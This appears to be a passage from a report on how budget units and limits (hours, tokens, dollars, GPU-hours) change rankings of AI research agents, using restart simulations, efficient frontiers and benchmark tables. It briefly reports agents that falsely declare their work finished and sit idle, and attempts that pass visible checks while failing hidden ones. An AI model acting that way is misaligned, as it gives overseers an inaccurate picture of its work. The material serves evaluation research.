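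They ran Opus 5.5 on the same tasks with a stated limit of either four or eight hours. With the eight-hour limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs on the aircraft task and 40 of the 48 on the storm task finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped after about an hour on the aircraft task. Cutting the eight-hour runs off at hour four would have kept most of their final scores, overstating how well Opus scores with a four-hour limit.

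Not every model adjusts its work to the stated time limit. On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and reached the same score whether its stated limit was eight or sixteen hours. Because models respond differently to a stated limit, the evaluator should run both agents again with a stated two-hour cap to compare them fairly at two hours.

How unfinished runs are scored also affects the comparison. *CheckerBench* (2026) applied cutoffs of 10 to 50 minutes to existing runs of agents that write tools for finding software bugs. It counted every run that had not finished by the cutoff as a failure. This measures how often an agent happens to finish early. An agent that has a working solution at minute 20 but keeps improving it until minute 55 fails at every cutoff.

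### Prompting the agent to continue

When an agent stops early, the harness can send a message telling it to keep working, as METR's did in the NanoGPT experiment. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao et al., 2026) used such a message in 12- and 24-hour runs on 25 tasks, most of which involved making AI software faster. The paper describes three runs in which the agent declared itself finished and then improved its score by 7.3%, 14.0% and 24.8%. These are selected examples, so the figures don't show the average gain from such a message. But in 51 of 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without one.

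Prompts can also fail completely. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents worked on GPU code with a budget of one billion tokens. The last improvement came at 231 million tokens. After that, the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. The harness restarted them, but each restart resumed the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop. On a token axis, the agents appear to have used the whole budget, although they stopped doing research after less than a quarter of it.

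Even when an agent resumes work, it may find nothing better. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the harness blocked early stops and required more work, but one run still ended with the starting solution as its answer. An agent can also replace a good solution with a worse one, as some did on Cole and colleagues' aircraft task. The evaluator should therefore score both the best solution so far and the last one.

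A score obtained by prompting an agent to continue measures the agent together with a persistent supervisor. All agents in a comparison should therefore get the same prompts under the same conditions. PostTrainBench's leaderboard has an ordinary entry for each of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and a separate one marked "Reprompted", for which someone manually told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early.

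### Simulating restarts

An agent that stops after two hours could make five attempts in ten hours. The evaluator can run all five or estimate the result from recorded runs. The method comes from benchmarking optimisation algorithms, which may give up quickly or search for a long time. Hansen and colleagues use simulated restarts to compare algorithms that succeed at different rates.

In their version, the evaluator first fixes a target score. A computer program draws recorded runs at random until it draws one that reached the target, and then adds up the cost of all the runs it drew. To get a score at a fixed budget *b* instead, the evaluator can change the stopping rule:

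1. Record several independent runs of the agent on the task. For each submission, note the score and how much of the chosen unit the agent had used by then.
2. Draw one run at random and add its spend to a running total.
3. Put the run back and draw again until the total reaches *b*.
4. If the last run goes over the budget, cut it at *b* and ignore its later submissions.
5. Keep the highest score among all the submissions that remain.
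6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about a thousand times and average the results.

Repeating this for several values of *b* gives a whole score-at-budget curve for an agent that restarts whenever it stops.

### An example with 30-minute and eight-hour runs

Suppose agent C always stops after 30 minutes and submits one solution at the end. Its four recorded runs scored 20, 30, 40 and 60. Agent D works for eight hours. Its average score is 5 after 30 minutes, 35 after two hours, 50 after four and 62 after eight.

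With a budget of 100 minutes, each simulation contains three complete runs of C and ten minutes of a fourth. The fourth adds nothing, because C has not submitted anything by then. With a budget of eight hours, each simulation contains 16 complete runs.

In this simple case, the average can also be calculated exactly. The best of *k* draws is at most 40 with probability (3/4)^*k*, at most 30 with probability (1/2)^*k*, and 20 with probability (1/4)^*k*. The expected best score is therefore

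60 − 20(3/4)^*k* − 10(1/2)^*k* − 10(1/4)^*k*

| Attempts by C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Expected best score | 37.5 | 45.6 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 |

The methods now give very different comparisons:

| Method | C | D | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry C's score forward to eight hours | 37.5 | 62 | One launch of each agent |
| Compare at 30 minutes | 37.5 | 5 | Early progress, with D planning for eight hours |
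| Restart C for eight hours | 59.8 | 62 | C with a harness that restarts it and keeps the best attempt |
| Prompt C to continue | Unknown | 62 | C with a persistent supervisor |

Only the prompting method needs new runs of C. The others use the existing records.

The budget unit affects how many attempts C gets. Suppose each of C's runs costs $10 and each of D's costs only $40, because D spends most of its eight hours waiting for cheap experiments. If both agents get the same dollar budget of $40, C has only four attempts, and its expected score falls from 59.8 to 53.0.

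The same records can also be used to compare agents at a fixed score. The average budget needed to reach a target is the total budget used by all runs, counting successful runs only up to the target, divided by the number of successes. C's four runs took two hours in total and one of them reached 60, so C needs two hours on average. If every run of D reaches 60 after seven hours, C is 3.5 times as fast, even though three of its four runs fail.

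### When simulated restarts mislead

Four runs are far too few to estimate the best of 16. The simulation cannot give a score above the best recorded run, and with 16 draws it almost always includes that run. Without the lucky 60 in its records, C's estimate at eight hours would fall from 59.8 to 40. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that, with 15 runs per algorithm, four successes against none is not significant at the 5% level.

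The method also assumes that a restarted agent behaves like the agent in the recorded runs. This is most plausible if the agent stopped by itself. If the evaluator cut the runs off at a cap, the simulation contains restarts the agent would not have made, and Hansen and colleagues warn that the results can then be too pessimistic at or beyond that cap.

Simulating restarts is also a problem for agents that pace themselves by the stated limit. Opus 5.5 used between 60 and 75% of the available time across limits that differed by a factor of 128. If it stops after seven of ten hours, the simulation fills the remaining three with the start of another run that Opus had planned for ten hours. A real restart would probably go differently if Opus were given a three-hour limit.

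An agent can keep some of its earlier work when it restarts. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which each session starts a new conversation but receives the best solution from earlier sessions. Because these sessions depend on each other, the evaluator can't simulate them by drawing independent runs and has to run the whole system.

### The argument that early stoppers are under-measured

In the joelbkr blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker of METR and a co-author argue that evaluators often give agents too little "labor" to show what they can do. They define enough labor as the point where an agent's performance levels off or, for readers who care about cost, where the agent has spent more than a human would on the same task.

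In *PostTrainBench*, one of their examples, they say Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models ran for an average of around two to four of the ten hours available, and that longer runs went with higher scores. They conclude that these agents could probably have done better. They make similar points about *PaperBench*, where human researchers had four times as long as the agents to replicate papers, and *WeirdML*, where agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take hundreds of dollars of human work.

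The correlation in *PostTrainBench* is weak evidence that more time would help, because better agents may simply be more persistent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower when it worked longer, with 17.2% after about five and a half hours at its high reasoning setting and 19.7% after about four hours at medium. Rank and colleagues got better evidence by also trying shorter caps. The score of GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept rising up to a cap of ten hours, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at about five. Extra time would therefore have helped some of the agents that stopped early more than others.

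Becker and his co-author rely more on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. They had expected agents' scores to level off quickly, since the models of the time seemed far too weak for such work. The score from a single attempt typically does level off, even on a logarithmic time axis. But when METR increased the number of attempts and kept the best, scores continued to rise. Becker and his co-author point out that a simple harness could therefore improve the score of one long run by making many short attempts in sequence and submitting the best.

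Their argument is convincing if the question is what a model can achieve with ten hours of work. The carried-forward score is still right for someone who starts the agent once, without such a harness, because they get the two-hour result.

More attempts also bring diminishing returns, with each doubling of the budget adding less than the one before. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two is on average 5.6 points above the mean, the best of four 10.3, the best of eight 14.2 and the best of sixteen 17.7. A reader commenting under the post similarly predicted returns that are at best logarithmic.

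### Parallel attempts

Independent attempts can run at the same time. Eight parallel one-hour attempts take one elapsed hour but eight summed hours, and they use eight times the tokens and eight times the GPU time of a single attempt. Suppose that each attempt has its own GPU and adds 200,000 new tokens, like the 50-turn run in the section on tokens:

| | Elapsed hours | Summed hours | GPU-hours | New tokens |
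|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Eight in parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 million |
| Eight in sequence | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 million |

On an axis of elapsed hours, an agent that runs eight attempts in parallel gets the best of eight scores in the time of one attempt. An evaluator who uses that axis should therefore state how many attempts ran at once and give every agent the same number. Running attempts in parallel makes no difference on the other axes.

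A single eight-hour run at the same pace also adds 1.6 million new tokens, but the model rereads a much longer history. With 400 turns and no summaries, it reads 321 million tokens, compared with 41 million for the eight short runs together. Restarts therefore look better when the budget counts reread tokens.

Agents that share their results don't speed up in proportion to their number. In Zhang and colleagues' system, going from one worker to fifteen cut elapsed time by a factor of about seven.

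### One long run or several short ones

How an evaluator fills the unused hours matters because several short attempts and one long run can score differently. The *Parallel Agent Teams* experiment in the section on GPU-hours favoured short attempts, but Cole and colleagues found in a randomised test that one long run did better. On five tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worked either once for the full time or twice for half the time each. When there were two attempts, the submission was the one that scored better on test cases the agent could see.

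The single long run beat the better of two half-length runs by 5.7 points (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). One half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full one, and choosing the better of two recovered 4.0 of those points. The long run won by 13 points on a model-training task and by 7 to 8 on the building and aircraft designs. On the other two tasks, where halving the time lowered the score least, the two approaches tied.

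Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter ones at equal GPU-hours, using GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on six tasks. The best of four shorter runs reached 102.6% of the long run's performance on tasks that involved a single computation, 96.9% on components made of several computations, and 77.3% on complete training or serving systems. Astra did better with long runs on all six tasks, while Opus did better with short ones on three.

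*SEAR* (2026), a study of robot control, suggests one reason for the difference. It compared one 60-minute session with the best of three 20-minute sessions. The long session won when an agent typically needed more than 20 minutes for its first success, because the short sessions then tended to end without one. An agent that has to build a training pipeline before its first result faces the same problem in short runs.

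Long sessions can also slow an agent's progress. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison by Liu and colleagues in which coding agents at first improved faster than independent sampling, but fell behind it as their sessions grew towards 100 million tokens. Several shorter sessions could then beat one long session with the same total budget.

### Splitting two dollars three ways

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, studied the same choice with a dollar budget. They used 216 competitive programming problems from the website Codeforces, where the task is to write a short program that passes hidden tests. Each problem had a budget of $2, which they spent in three ways:

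- one run of SWE-agent, a coding agent that can write, execute and debug programs
- three independent runs of SWE-agent with a third of the money each, or about 67 cents
- as many single model calls as the money allowed, each producing a complete solution without running any code

A problem counted as solved if the Codeforces judge accepted any of the solutions. Single calls solved more problems than either agent arrangement at every level of spending, for all the models and at all three difficulty levels. They also did better when Dong and Shigida set the budget in model calls instead of dollars, with a limit of 50 calls per problem. Agents often stuck with algorithms that were too slow, and some kept making small changes to the same wrong approach.

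The paper also derives a rule for choosing what to repeat. If an attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget of *C* dollars pays for *C*/*c* attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

Suppose a single call costs 10 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time. Dividing −ln(1 − p) by the cost in dollars, where p is the success rate, gives 3.6 for the call and 1.6 for the agent run, so the calls are the better choice. With $2, the chance that all twenty calls fail is 0.08%, compared with 4% for two agent runs.

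The empirical result probably doesn't carry over to machine-learning research. A programming problem fits into one prompt, and a single call has a reasonable chance of solving it. A single call can't run an experiment and learn from the result, so on many research tasks its *p* is close to zero, and repeating it a thousand times would not help. The formula also assumes that an agent either solves a task or fails, whereas a research score can keep improving. But the formula is still useful for deciding how long each agent run should be. Because SWE-agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, runs of limited length were the most economical, even though longer runs succeeded more often.

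### Choosing the best attempt without the final score

Keeping the best attempt only works if someone can tell which attempt is best. Codeforces has a judge, and Becker and his co-author note that agents on RE-Bench can typically see their scores as they work. In *OWE-Bench*, however, agents see only some of the test cases, and the final score depends on hidden ones.

Cole and colleagues tested how much this matters on 21 of their tasks. For each model and task, they chose whichever of eight attempts scored best on the visible cases. Its hidden score averaged 6.4 points higher than a random attempt's, about half the gain from choosing by the hidden score. In machine learning and physical engineering, the visible cases recovered 71% of the possible gain, but only 34% in software. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones. On a task about detecting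 faults in machine bearings, every attempt had a perfect visible score, so the visible scores could not be used to choose between them.

A best-of-eight score selected by hidden results therefore overstates what a user could get from eight attempts. In simulated restarts, the evaluator can avoid this by changing step 5 to pick the submission with the highest visible score and record its hidden score, as Jaffe and Sherburn do within a single run.

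## How a change of unit reorders agents

The same recorded runs can put different agents in first place depending on whether the budget is measured in hours or dollars. An agent that costs more per hour gets fewer hours for the same money, so a cheaper agent can overtake it if it uses the extra hours well.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose agents P and Q have score curves *S*_P(*h*) and *S*_Q(*h*), where *h* is the budget in hours, and cost *c*_P and *c*_Q dollars per hour. Each cost is a conversion factor, the amount of one unit an agent uses per unit of another. With *x* dollars, P can work for *x*/*c*_P hours, so its curve in dollars is *S*_P(*x*/*c*_P). Changing the unit from hours to dollars stretches P's curve horizontally by a factor of *c*_P and Q's by a factor of *c*_Q, but doesn't change the scores.

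If the two factors are equal, only the labels on the axis change. If they differ, one curve moves relative to the other. Let P lead at *h* hours, and give both agents the money that P needs for those *h* hours. Q can then work *k* = *c*_P/*c*_Q times as long as P, and it takes the lead if

*S*_Q(*kh*) − *S*_Q(*h*) > *S*_P(*h*) − *S*_Q(*h*)

The left side is what Q gains from its extra hours, and the right side is the lead it has to make up. Q can therefore close the gap only if it costs less per hour and its curve is still rising.

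For example, suppose the scores of agents P and Q both follow *S* = *a* + 0.1 log₂(hours), so each doubling of the hours adds 0.1. P has *a* = 0.55 and costs $40 an hour, while Q has *a* = 0.40 and costs $10 an hour.

| Budget for each agent | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| $40 | 0.55 (1 hour) | 0.60 (4 hours) |
| $160 | 0.75 (4 hours) | 0.80 (16 hours) |

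At equal hours, P always leads by 0.15. At equal dollars, Q works four times as long. Those two doublings add 0.20 to its score, so Q always leads by 0.05. The order flips once P costs more than about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as much per hour as Q.

The slope of the curves matters as much as the prices. If each doubling of hours added only 0.05, four times the hours would add 0.10 to Q's score and P would still lead. Q would need eight times the hours to match P's score.

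Changing the unit can also reverse the ranking when agents are compared by the budget they need to reach a fixed score. To reach 0.60, P needs 1.4 hours and Q needs 4, so P is 2.8 times as fast. But P's hourly price is four times Q's, so reaching that score costs $57 with P and $40 with Q. For curves of any shape, an agent that reaches a score k times as fast as its rival costs more to get there if its hourly price is more than k times as high.

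The same reasoning works for any two units. The average price of a token converts tokens to dollars, and the average number of GPUs in use converts elapsed hours to GPU-hours.

The factor can change during a real run. A model rereads a longer history on each turn, so an agent may cost more per hour late in a run than early on. This makes the stretch uneven, but Q still overtakes P if it scores higher after spending the same amount. The factor can also differ between tasks, so an evaluator should convert each run separately before averaging, instead of stretching an averaged curve by an average price.

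### When no change of unit can flip the order

Changing the unit from hours to dollars keeps two agents in the same order if their hourly costs are equal, or if the leader also costs less per hour. Suppose agent P leads agent Q at every number of hours and costs less per hour. The same number of dollars then buys P more hours than Q. P would already lead with only Q's hours, and the extra hours can't lower its best score so far.

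Flat curves also prevent a reversal, because extra hours don't help an agent that has stopped improving. If Q levelled off at 0.54, P would win at any budget that buys it at least one hour, even if that hour cost $4,000. Once both agents have levelled off, the one with the higher final score leads in every unit. If only one agent ever reaches a given score, it ranks first in any comparison of the budget needed to reach that score.

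If one agent costs three times as much per hour as another, an evaluator can check whether the choice of unit matters by asking whether the cheaper agent would catch up if it had three times the hours.

Other choices can change a comparison even when the unit stays the same. METR's two best agents swapped ranks when METR assumed that human work cost less, and *TasteVal* gave two very different growth rates depending on whether it compared compute or scores.

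### How much conversion factors differ

A fourfold difference in cost per hour, as in the example, is realistic. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where agents work with an archive of scanned financial records, Claude Opus 5.5 took less time in total than GPT-6.1 Sol (24.9 hours against 44.4) but cost more ($328 against $130). Per hour, Opus cost $13.20 and Sol $2.90, a ratio of 4.5.

The ratio was larger in a small study by Potash (2026), *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*. Six models each played 68 games in which they had to identify a Wikipedia paragraph by asking yes/no questions. These were the totals for each model:

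| Model | Cost | Elapsed hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | $16 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $21 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $66 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | $69 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | $70 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $121 | 3.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive model and the second fastest. It cost about 14 times as much per hour as GLM-5.3, the cheapest. A provider outage lengthened Opus 5's time, but the rankings by cost and by time would differ even without that model.

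The conversion factor between tokens and time depends on an agent's harness as well as its model. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) weights tokens roughly by price, so that an output token counts four times as much as a new input token and a cached input token counts a tenth as much. A DeepSeek model used 0.35 million of these weighted tokens per task in the OpenCode harness and 1.69 million in Claude Code, nearly five times as many. Average session times for all nine combinations of model and harness were between 7.7 and 18 minutes, so DeepSeek must have used at least twice as many tokens per minute in Claude Code as in OpenCode.

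Part of the factor comes from the provider. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents as they operate a computer, removes this part by recalculating each model's time as if it generated 100 tokens per second. On that basis, Astra is faster than Opus, which writes about 14% more tokens per task. Evaluators can do this recalculation without new runs if they have logged tokens and the time spent outside the model.

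### An earlier version of the problem

The same problem arises when researchers compare trained models. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) examines three common measures of a model's efficiency: parameter count, arithmetic operations per example, and speed. It finds that a model can look efficient by one measure and inefficient by another, and that researchers often reported only some of these measures.

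One reported reversal concerns image classification. The EfficientNet family offered some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost when cost was measured in parameters or operations. Swin Transformers did better when cost was measured as the time to process an image on a particular GPU. An operation count doesn't reflect how many operations can run at the same time or how long the chip spends moving data. The two families had different conversion factors between operations and seconds.

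EfficientNet's designers used an automated search that optimised for few operations, so it is unsurprising that the models did well by that measure. Similarly, a research agent whose developer tunes its harness to save tokens will probably look better when budgets are measured in tokens than in hours.

Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, found a similar mismatch between operation count and running time in language models. Funnel Transformer needs fewer operations than the older BERT but ran more slowly. For small inputs, the software's fixed overhead for launching each step took longer than the arithmetic, so reducing the arithmetic did not save time.

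Dehghani and colleagues found that the measures mostly agree within a single model family. They recommend plotting quality against every available measure of resource use and limiting claims of efficiency to the setup tested. This advice also applies to agents, but an agent can decide during a run how much to use, whereas a trained model's resource use per example is fairly fixed.

### The efficient frontier

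With more than two agents, the efficient frontier shows which are worth considering. To find it, an evaluator can sort the agents by budget used, from lowest to highest, and keep each one that scores higher than all those before it.

Barring ties, the agent with the highest score is on the frontier in every unit, because no other agent scores as high. The agent with the lowest spend in a given unit is also on the frontier for that unit, however low its score. Changing the unit can change which agents other than the top scorer are on the frontier.

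### Seven models on 36 tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Seven tasks involved developing models, 15 making software faster, 10 solving puzzles and four writing GPU code. In each task, the agent had between two and twelve hours to improve a working but deliberately weak starting solution. The score, from 0 to 1, compares the final solution with the starting one and an expert's. All models used the same harness, Claude Code, and made three attempts at each task, or 756 runs in total.

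These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Average score | Average best of three | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | $89.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | $33.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | $16.50 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | $3.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | $4.30 |

The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code, had average scores of 0.652 and 0.587. The costs are for one attempt and cover only the model's tokens, not the hardware for experiments.

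GPT-5.5 used the fewest tokens, 3.2 million per task, followed by Gemini with 6.0 million. GLM-5.2 used the most, 29.4 million, or about nine times as many as GPT-5.5. It cost only twice as much, though, because its tokens cost $1.12 per million on average, compared with $5.16 for GPT-5.5.

Whether GLM is on the efficient frontier depends on the budget unit. In tokens, only GPT-5.5 and Opus are on the frontier. GLM is off it because Opus scored higher and used fewer tokens. In dollars, GLM is also on the frontier, because Opus is the only model that scored higher and it cost 2.7 times as much. In elapsed time, Gemini is on the frontier because it was the fastest, at 66 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 is too, because it took 70 minutes and scored slightly higher than Gemini. GPT-5.5 and Opus are on the frontier in all three units.

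GLM's place on the dollar frontier is not secure. It leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.019, and GPT-5.5 gained the same amount when Li, Yang and colleagues ran it in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. If the score is the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 beats GLM at half the cost.

The dollar figures also depend on the researchers' decision not to discount cached input tokens. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5's prices per million tokens as $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. An average of $5.16 therefore means almost all its tokens were input. If 96% of that input had come from the cache, as in the earlier 50-turn example, GPT-5.5's cost would have fallen by more than 80%. The twofold cost difference between GLM and GPT-5.5 would remain only if caching reduced GLM's cost by about the same percentage.

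Conversion factors also varied by type of task. The GPU-code tasks cost the most on average, but the model-development tasks took the most time for every model. An agent's average cost per hour over all 36 tasks would be a poor estimate of its cost per hour on either type.

### Ten agents with the same three caps

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents the larger project of turning the same 30-billion-parameter base model into a useful assistant. The caps were 1,000 GPU-hours, $300 of API credit for the agent's own model calls, and 144 elapsed hours. The agents shared a cluster of 64 GPUs, and each could hold up to 16 at once.

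The researchers tested the finished assistants on 20 benchmarks and measured progress on 12 of them, using a scale where 0% is the base model's score and 100% is the score of NVIDIA Instruct, the version of the model that NVIDIA itself trained as an assistant. An agent's progress is its median over the 12 benchmarks.

The table orders the agents by progress. The total is API cost plus GPU time priced at $2.50 an hour, the rate from *TasteVal*. A bold figure means the agent is on the efficient frontier for that column.

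| Agent | Progress | GPU-hours | API cost | Total cost | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | **761** | **$288** | **$2,191** | The agent |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | **613** | **$16** | **$1,549** | The agent |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 932 | $45 | $2,375 | The agent |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | **303** | $299 | **$1,057** | API credit |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 1,000 | $127 | $2,627 | Deadline |
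| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 974 | $53 | $2,488 | The agent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | **19** | **$7** | **$55** | The agent |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 999 | $116 | $2,614 | The agent |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 666 | $51 | $1,716 | The agent |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 637 | $49 | $1,642 | The agent |

Grok 4.7 is on the frontier by GPU-hours, because each of the three agents that made more progress used at least twice as many. It is off the frontier by API cost, because it was the most expensive agent and ranked fourth in progress. It is back on the frontier when the budget is API cost plus GPU time at $2.50 an hour.

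The order changes because the agents differ in how much they spend on API calls per GPU-hour. Grok spent about $0.99 and MiniMax less than $0.03, a ratio of almost 40. Counting only API dollars therefore captures Grok's expensive reasoning but not the GPU time it saved compared with MiniMax.

The exact GPU price matters little here. Grok's total is lower than MiniMax's if

299 + 303*r* < 16 + 613*r*

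where *r* is the price of a GPU-hour. This holds for any price above about $0.91, and at those prices Grok also costs less than the other two agents that made more progress. The study's own estimate of what its GPUs would cost to rent works out at about $3.20 an hour, which gives the same frontier as $2.50.

Measuring the budget in elapsed hours would remove Grok again, because MiniMax made more progress in less time. MiniMax joined the project 48 hours late, so it worked for at most 96 hours, while Grok worked for 102.

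Grok's position does not depend on the choice of benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also asked people to compare the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the score is the resulting rating, adjusted for the answers' length and formatting, Grok is still on the frontier by GPU-hours and total cost, and still off it by API cost. MiniMax, however, drops off the frontier by GPU-hours and total cost, because people preferred the assistant that Grok trained.

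### Which cap ended each run

Only two of the ten runs ended at a cap. Grok used up its API credit at hour 102 with about 700 GPU-hours left, and Muse Spark worked until the deadline and had also used its 1,000 GPU-hours by then. The other eight agents ended their own runs, although DeepSeek had only about one GPU-hour left and Astra only $12 of credit. Gemini stopped at hour 12, after its assistant had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test Gemini had put together itself.

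Equal caps therefore did not give the agents equal budgets in any one unit. The caps allowed $0.30 of API credit per GPU-hour. An agent that keeps working runs out of credit first if it spends more than that per GPU-hour, as Grok did, and runs out of GPU-hours first if it spends less. At its rate, Grok would have needed about $990 of credit to use 1,000 GPU-hours. With a larger credit cap, it could have kept working until the deadline, and its result might have been better. The sizes the organisers chose for the caps also influenced which agents could use their full allowance.

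Neither GPU-hours nor API cost predicted how much progress an agent made. The rank correlation between GPU-hours and progress was −0.01. A value of 1 would mean that agents with more GPU-hours always made more progress, and 0 means no relationship. For API cost, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.20. With ten agents, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Gemini and DeepSeek both reached 41%, but DeepSeek used more than 50 times as many GPU-hours.

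Some of the time and compute that the agents used had little to do with their final results. Astra devoted about half its GPU time to experiments with a training method that it never used in a submission. According to Astra's own description, the training jobs that produced its final model took 8.7 of the agent's 761 GPU-hours. Other agents lost time to memory errors and full storage, and one of Kimi's jobs waited almost 31 hours in the queue.

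### End points instead of curves

The frontiers above use only each agent's final score and total spend. Checking the condition for a reversal requires each agent's whole curve of score against spend, because the condition depends on what one agent had achieved by the time it had spent as much as another. The table doesn't show Astra's best model after 303 GPU-hours, the point at which Grok's run ended.

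Astra may well have been ahead by then. It submitted its final model at hour 43, although it kept working until at least hour 128. If it used GPUs at a steady rate, it had used between 225 and 260 GPU-hours by hour 43. On a curve of the best score so far, Astra would then reach 76% with fewer GPU-hours than Grok needed for 47%, and Grok would lose its place on the GPU-hour frontier. Grok would also lose its place on the total-cost frontier, since Astra would have spent less than $1,000 by hour 43.

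The number of runs is also small. *RSI Arena* ran each agent once on one base model, and a frontier built from single runs tends to select lucky ones. In the seven-model study, Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.587 over all its attempts but 0.729 when only the best of three counted, so one attempt per task could have placed it far too high or too low. Scoring can also cause small changes. After a second stage of training in *RSI Arena*, MiniMax's progress fell from 57% to 39%, largely because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the benchmarks required.

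Finally, the agents chose how much to spend, so the correlations don't show what a larger budget would do for any one of them. An agent may spend little because it has found a good solution early, or because it gives up too easily. In the benchmark of system-level performance, all nine combinations of model and harness averaged no more than 15% of their two-hour limit. Doubling that limit would probably have changed little, but two more hours of actual work might still have helped.

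## What a curve shows that a score at one budget hides

A score at one budget does not show whether an agent was still improving when its budget ran out, or whether another agent would soon have overtaken it. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, nine models worked on 29 machine-learning research tasks for 24 hours each. They saw a validation score after every submission, but their results came from a hidden test. GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and had a higher average hidden score than Claude Fable 5.1 for about the first three hours, after which Fable was ahead. If the agents had worked the same way under shorter caps, a two-hour benchmark would have ranked Astra above Fable, and a twelve-hour benchmark would have reversed the order.

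A twelve-hour cap would also have stopped many agents before they produced their best work. Muse Spark 1.3 was still improving after hour 12 in about 79% of its runs, and the Qwen and Grok models in about 76%.

Whether a curve looks flat depends partly on how the evaluator scales the scores. Bespoke Labs convert each task's raw metric into a reward between 0 and 1. For one group of tasks the reward is *u*/(1 + *u*), where *u* is the agent's improvement over a simple baseline divided by the improvement of a strong reference solution. An agent that matches the reference gets 0.5, one that improves twice as much gets 0.67, and one that improves three times as much gets 0.75. The curve therefore flattens even if the agent improves at a constant rate.

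### Which agent gains most from a larger budget

Induction Labs' benchmark FrontierML, released in October 2026, tests agents at three budgets in dollars. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), agents had 12 hours on a machine without GPUs and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. Over 21 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 45.4 points on the smallest budget, 52.4 on the middle one and 58.8 on the largest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's average was 25.5 on the smallest budget and 29.6 on the largest.

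Opus gained about three points per doubling of the budget, both below and above $50, so its curve shows no sign of levelling off. Kimi gained about one point per doubling, so Opus's lead grew from 20 points at $10 to 29 at $200. A test at $10 alone would have understated the lead at larger budgets. The choice of budget within this range doesn't change which of the two ranks higher, though, because Kimi scored far lower with $200 than Opus did with $10.

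*EdgeBench* reports scores for five models at several points during 12-hour runs, with three runs per model on 134 tasks. Thirty-nine of the tasks are scientific or machine-learning problems, and the rest cover software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games.

| Average best score so far | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Gain from hour 2 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
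| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

The models rank in the same order at 2, 6 and 12 hours, so an evaluator who wanted only a ranking could have stopped after two hours. But the gap between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 halved, from 3.7 points to 1.9 by hour 12. GLM-5.1 closed 1.7 points of the gap between hours 6 and 12, and if it gained as much with each further doubling of the time, it would overtake GPT-5.4 after about 26 hours. Part of the gain may be due to the provider, because GPT-5.4 was less reliably available in the second half of the experiment.

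The table also lets us compare how long agents took to reach the same score. Opus 4.8 scored almost the same after two hours as GPT-5.4 did after twelve, so it reached that score about six times as fast. This difference in speed can't be worked out from their 12-hour scores of 51.3 and 39.3 alone.

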